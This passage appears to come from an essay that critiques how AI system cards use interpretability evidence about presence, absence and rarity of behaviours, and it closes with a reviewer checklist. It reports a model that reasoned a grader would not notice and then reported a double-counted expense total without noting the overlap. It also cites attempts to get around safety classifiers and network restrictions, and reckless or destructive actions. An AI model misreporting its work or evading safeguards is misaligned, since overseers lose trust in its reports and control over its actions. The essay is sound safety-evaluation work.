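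The results are presence claims. In one task, the model audited expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The decoded descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

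This is useful as a lead, but it can't show that other transcripts contain nothing similar. The activations also came from an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that such a method can hallucinate the thoughts it should report, so even a claim that a thought is present needs a causal check. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, so a reconstruction score would be a natural figure to publish beside the examples.

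In the same card, Anthropic's figures for rare behaviour come from monitoring what the model did. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This limit of one in 10,000 covers only behaviour the monitors could recognise.

Other cards from 2026 also use interpretability to investigate particular behaviour. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for this. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes from the model's internals that it represents some of its reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while it takes them. Claims like these don't need a completeness figure, but using them to argue that a model has no hidden goals would require one.

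Anthropic's safety-case sketch also sets no minimum for completeness measures such as explained variance or loss recovered, and relies instead on the tests with planted misbehaviour. Ideally, a safety case would end in a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but Anthropic deliberately left out a target risk and the probabilities for each step. In a later post, Anthropic called full safety cases for misaligned models uncharted territory and said it had never completed one.

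*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside review of another 2026 card, found some of that card's verdicts more confident than the methods justified. One reason was that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so they might share its assumptions. The same concern applies to Opus 5 because Claude investigated the transcripts and summarised the findings, although people reviewed the output.

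### A checklist for reviewers

1. Is the claim about presence, absence or rarity? Evidence for presence doesn't establish the other two.
2. What does the completeness figure measure, on which inputs and against what baseline?
3. Did the researchers study the released version of the model, on inputs it can't distinguish from real use?
4. For presence, did changing the mechanism in the original model change its behaviour as predicted?
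5. For absence, how many planted mechanisms did the method find and miss, and did the searchers know what to look for?
6. For rarity, what are k and q for a whole output, and how many inputs went into the estimate of k?
7. If the argument treats the residual as harmless, did anyone test this, for example by swapping residuals between prompts?
8. Did anyone train the model against the features or scores that now serve as evidence?
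9. Would the other safeguards miss the same failures?
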